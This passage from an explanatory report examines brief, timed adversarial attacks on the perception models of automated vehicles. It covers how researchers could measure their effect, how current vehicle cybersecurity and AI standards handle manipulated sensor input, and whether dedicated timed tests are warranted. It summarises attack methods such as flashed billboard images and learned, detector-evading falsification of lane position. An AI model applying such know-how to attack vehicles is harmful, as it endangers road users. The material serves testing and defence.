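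To test whether the model's memory prolongs the damage, researchers can run a second copy of the model on the unaltered images from the same drive, without letting it control the car. When the attack ends, they replace the attacked model's memory with the copy's and leave the car where it is. Unlike clearing the memory, this leaves the model with a correct record of the road. If the collision rate falls from 30% to 28%, memory contributed little, whereas a fall to 10% means memory caused most of the damage. In a simulator, researchers can also put the car back where it would have been without the attack and leave the disturbed memory in place.

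Measuring an attack's effect on the collision rate takes many drives. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 200 drives with the attack and 200 without. For a rise from 2% to 4%, they need about 1,100 of each. If the adversary is a trained network, they should also train it several times.

### What standards require for manipulated sensor input

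ISO/SAE 21434 is an international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it identify the ways an attacker could carry out each threat and rate how feasible each attack is, as *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes. One rating method adds up points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the vehicle, window of opportunity and equipment that an attack requires, so a lower total means an easier attack.

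*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) scores the feasibility of attacks that falsify a car's reported lane position in a simulated lane-keeping system. Lower scores mean more feasible attacks. A version that learns from recorded network traffic scores 8 points (high feasibility), while one that needs confidential design data scores 21 (low feasibility), even though both push the car about 1.25 metres off course. Sending random values scores 1 point.

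The standard then combines feasibility with the severity of the harm to get a risk value, without considering the chance of detection. One detector flagged the random values 99.9% of the time and no detector flagged the learned attack more than 2.4% of the time, yet both attacks received the maximum risk value of 5. For this reason, ud din and Ahmed propose changing the formula to lower the risk value of attacks that detectors catch.

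The rating doesn't have a separate factor for critical moments either. In ud din and Ahmed's scoring, the "window of opportunity" depends on how easily the attacker can record data and gain access to the network. A sparse attack also needs a suitable situation on the road, which may last a fraction of a second.

In countries that apply UN Regulation 155, manufacturers must comply with it before they can get a new type of vehicle approved. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example of manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The approval authority then tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on high risks.

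These duties are broad enough to include a half-second image on a billboard, but the listed countermeasures fit that attack poorly. For manipulated sensor information, the regulation requires measures against unauthorised access, and for interference with sensors, it requires security controls on systems with remote access, but an attacker with a screen needs neither unauthorised nor remote access. If the listed countermeasure isn't sufficient, the manufacturer must find another, but only for risks that its own assessment has identified. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) also finds that Regulation 155 concentrates on software and network risks, and that ISO/SAE 21434 doesn't treat threats to combined sensor data in depth.

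*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when perception or decision-making isn't good enough for the situation. ISO's published scope for the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. Low sun that hides an oncoming car for three frames would therefore probably fall under the standard, but a light that an attacker used to the same effect would not.

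ISO/PAS 8800 deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes it as the most comprehensive of the compared standards on the risks of machine learning. The standard's recommendations include robustness testing, redundancy and more varied training data. A manufacturer could test robustness on single images or by altering every frame, without ever testing a brief attack at a critical moment.

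None of the four documents appears to require a test of brief or timed attacks.

### UN rules on automated driving in 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. They contain common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates the decision to 24 June and gives January 2027 as the start date.

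Draft UN Regulation 185, one of the new rules, isn't yet in force as of early December. Under a United Nations legal notice (2026), the parties to the underlying agreement have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

The regulation on automated driving systems is unlikely to prescribe a particular attack test. Session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe an approach that relies less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. A companion regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A manufacturer could include brief attacks in any of these tests.

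The cybersecurity details are still under discussion. A UN task force's September agenda, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, included a review of the cyber requirements in the new regulation. In October, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises as avoiding AI test procedures for individual products. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. This might not cover a false image on a screen, which leaves the control unit working normally.

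### Whether brief attacks deserve their own tests

The argument for adding such tests is that ordinary ones can easily miss the problem. Under 1% of the scenes in Jha and colleagues' fault-injection study were critical, so a test that corrupts randomly chosen frames will mostly hit harmless moments. A car could pass that test and still fail whenever an error arrives just before the last moment it could brake in time.

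One objection to assuming an attack on only a few frames is that an attacker has easier options. A timed attack that requires expert skill and confidential knowledge of the driving model would probably score close to the 21 points of ud din and Ahmed's more demanding attack. An attacker who has reached the vehicle's network may also have no reason to stop after three frames. In ud din and Ahmed's simulation, the learned attack lasted 9.6 seconds and rarely triggered an alarm. Although it falsified a position signal instead of video, it weakens the argument that attacks must be brief to stay hidden.

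Ordinary failures also compete strongly with attacks for testing time, because they happen without an attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues assign the same high risk level to an adversarial sticker on a vehicle and an unfamiliar object that the network fails to recognise.

These objections are good reasons not to begin with elaborate simulated attackers, but they are weaker against a simple timed test that covers faults as well as attacks. A tester could hide an oncoming car or add a false obstacle for one, three or ten frames, at several points before and after the last point where the car could brake in time. Glare, a dropped frame or an attack could all cause such an error, and the tester wouldn't need to calculate a perturbation. To include the effects of memory, the tester would have to change the images, not just the list of detected objects. Tests with a trained adversary could then focus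 on the durations and positions at which the car failed.
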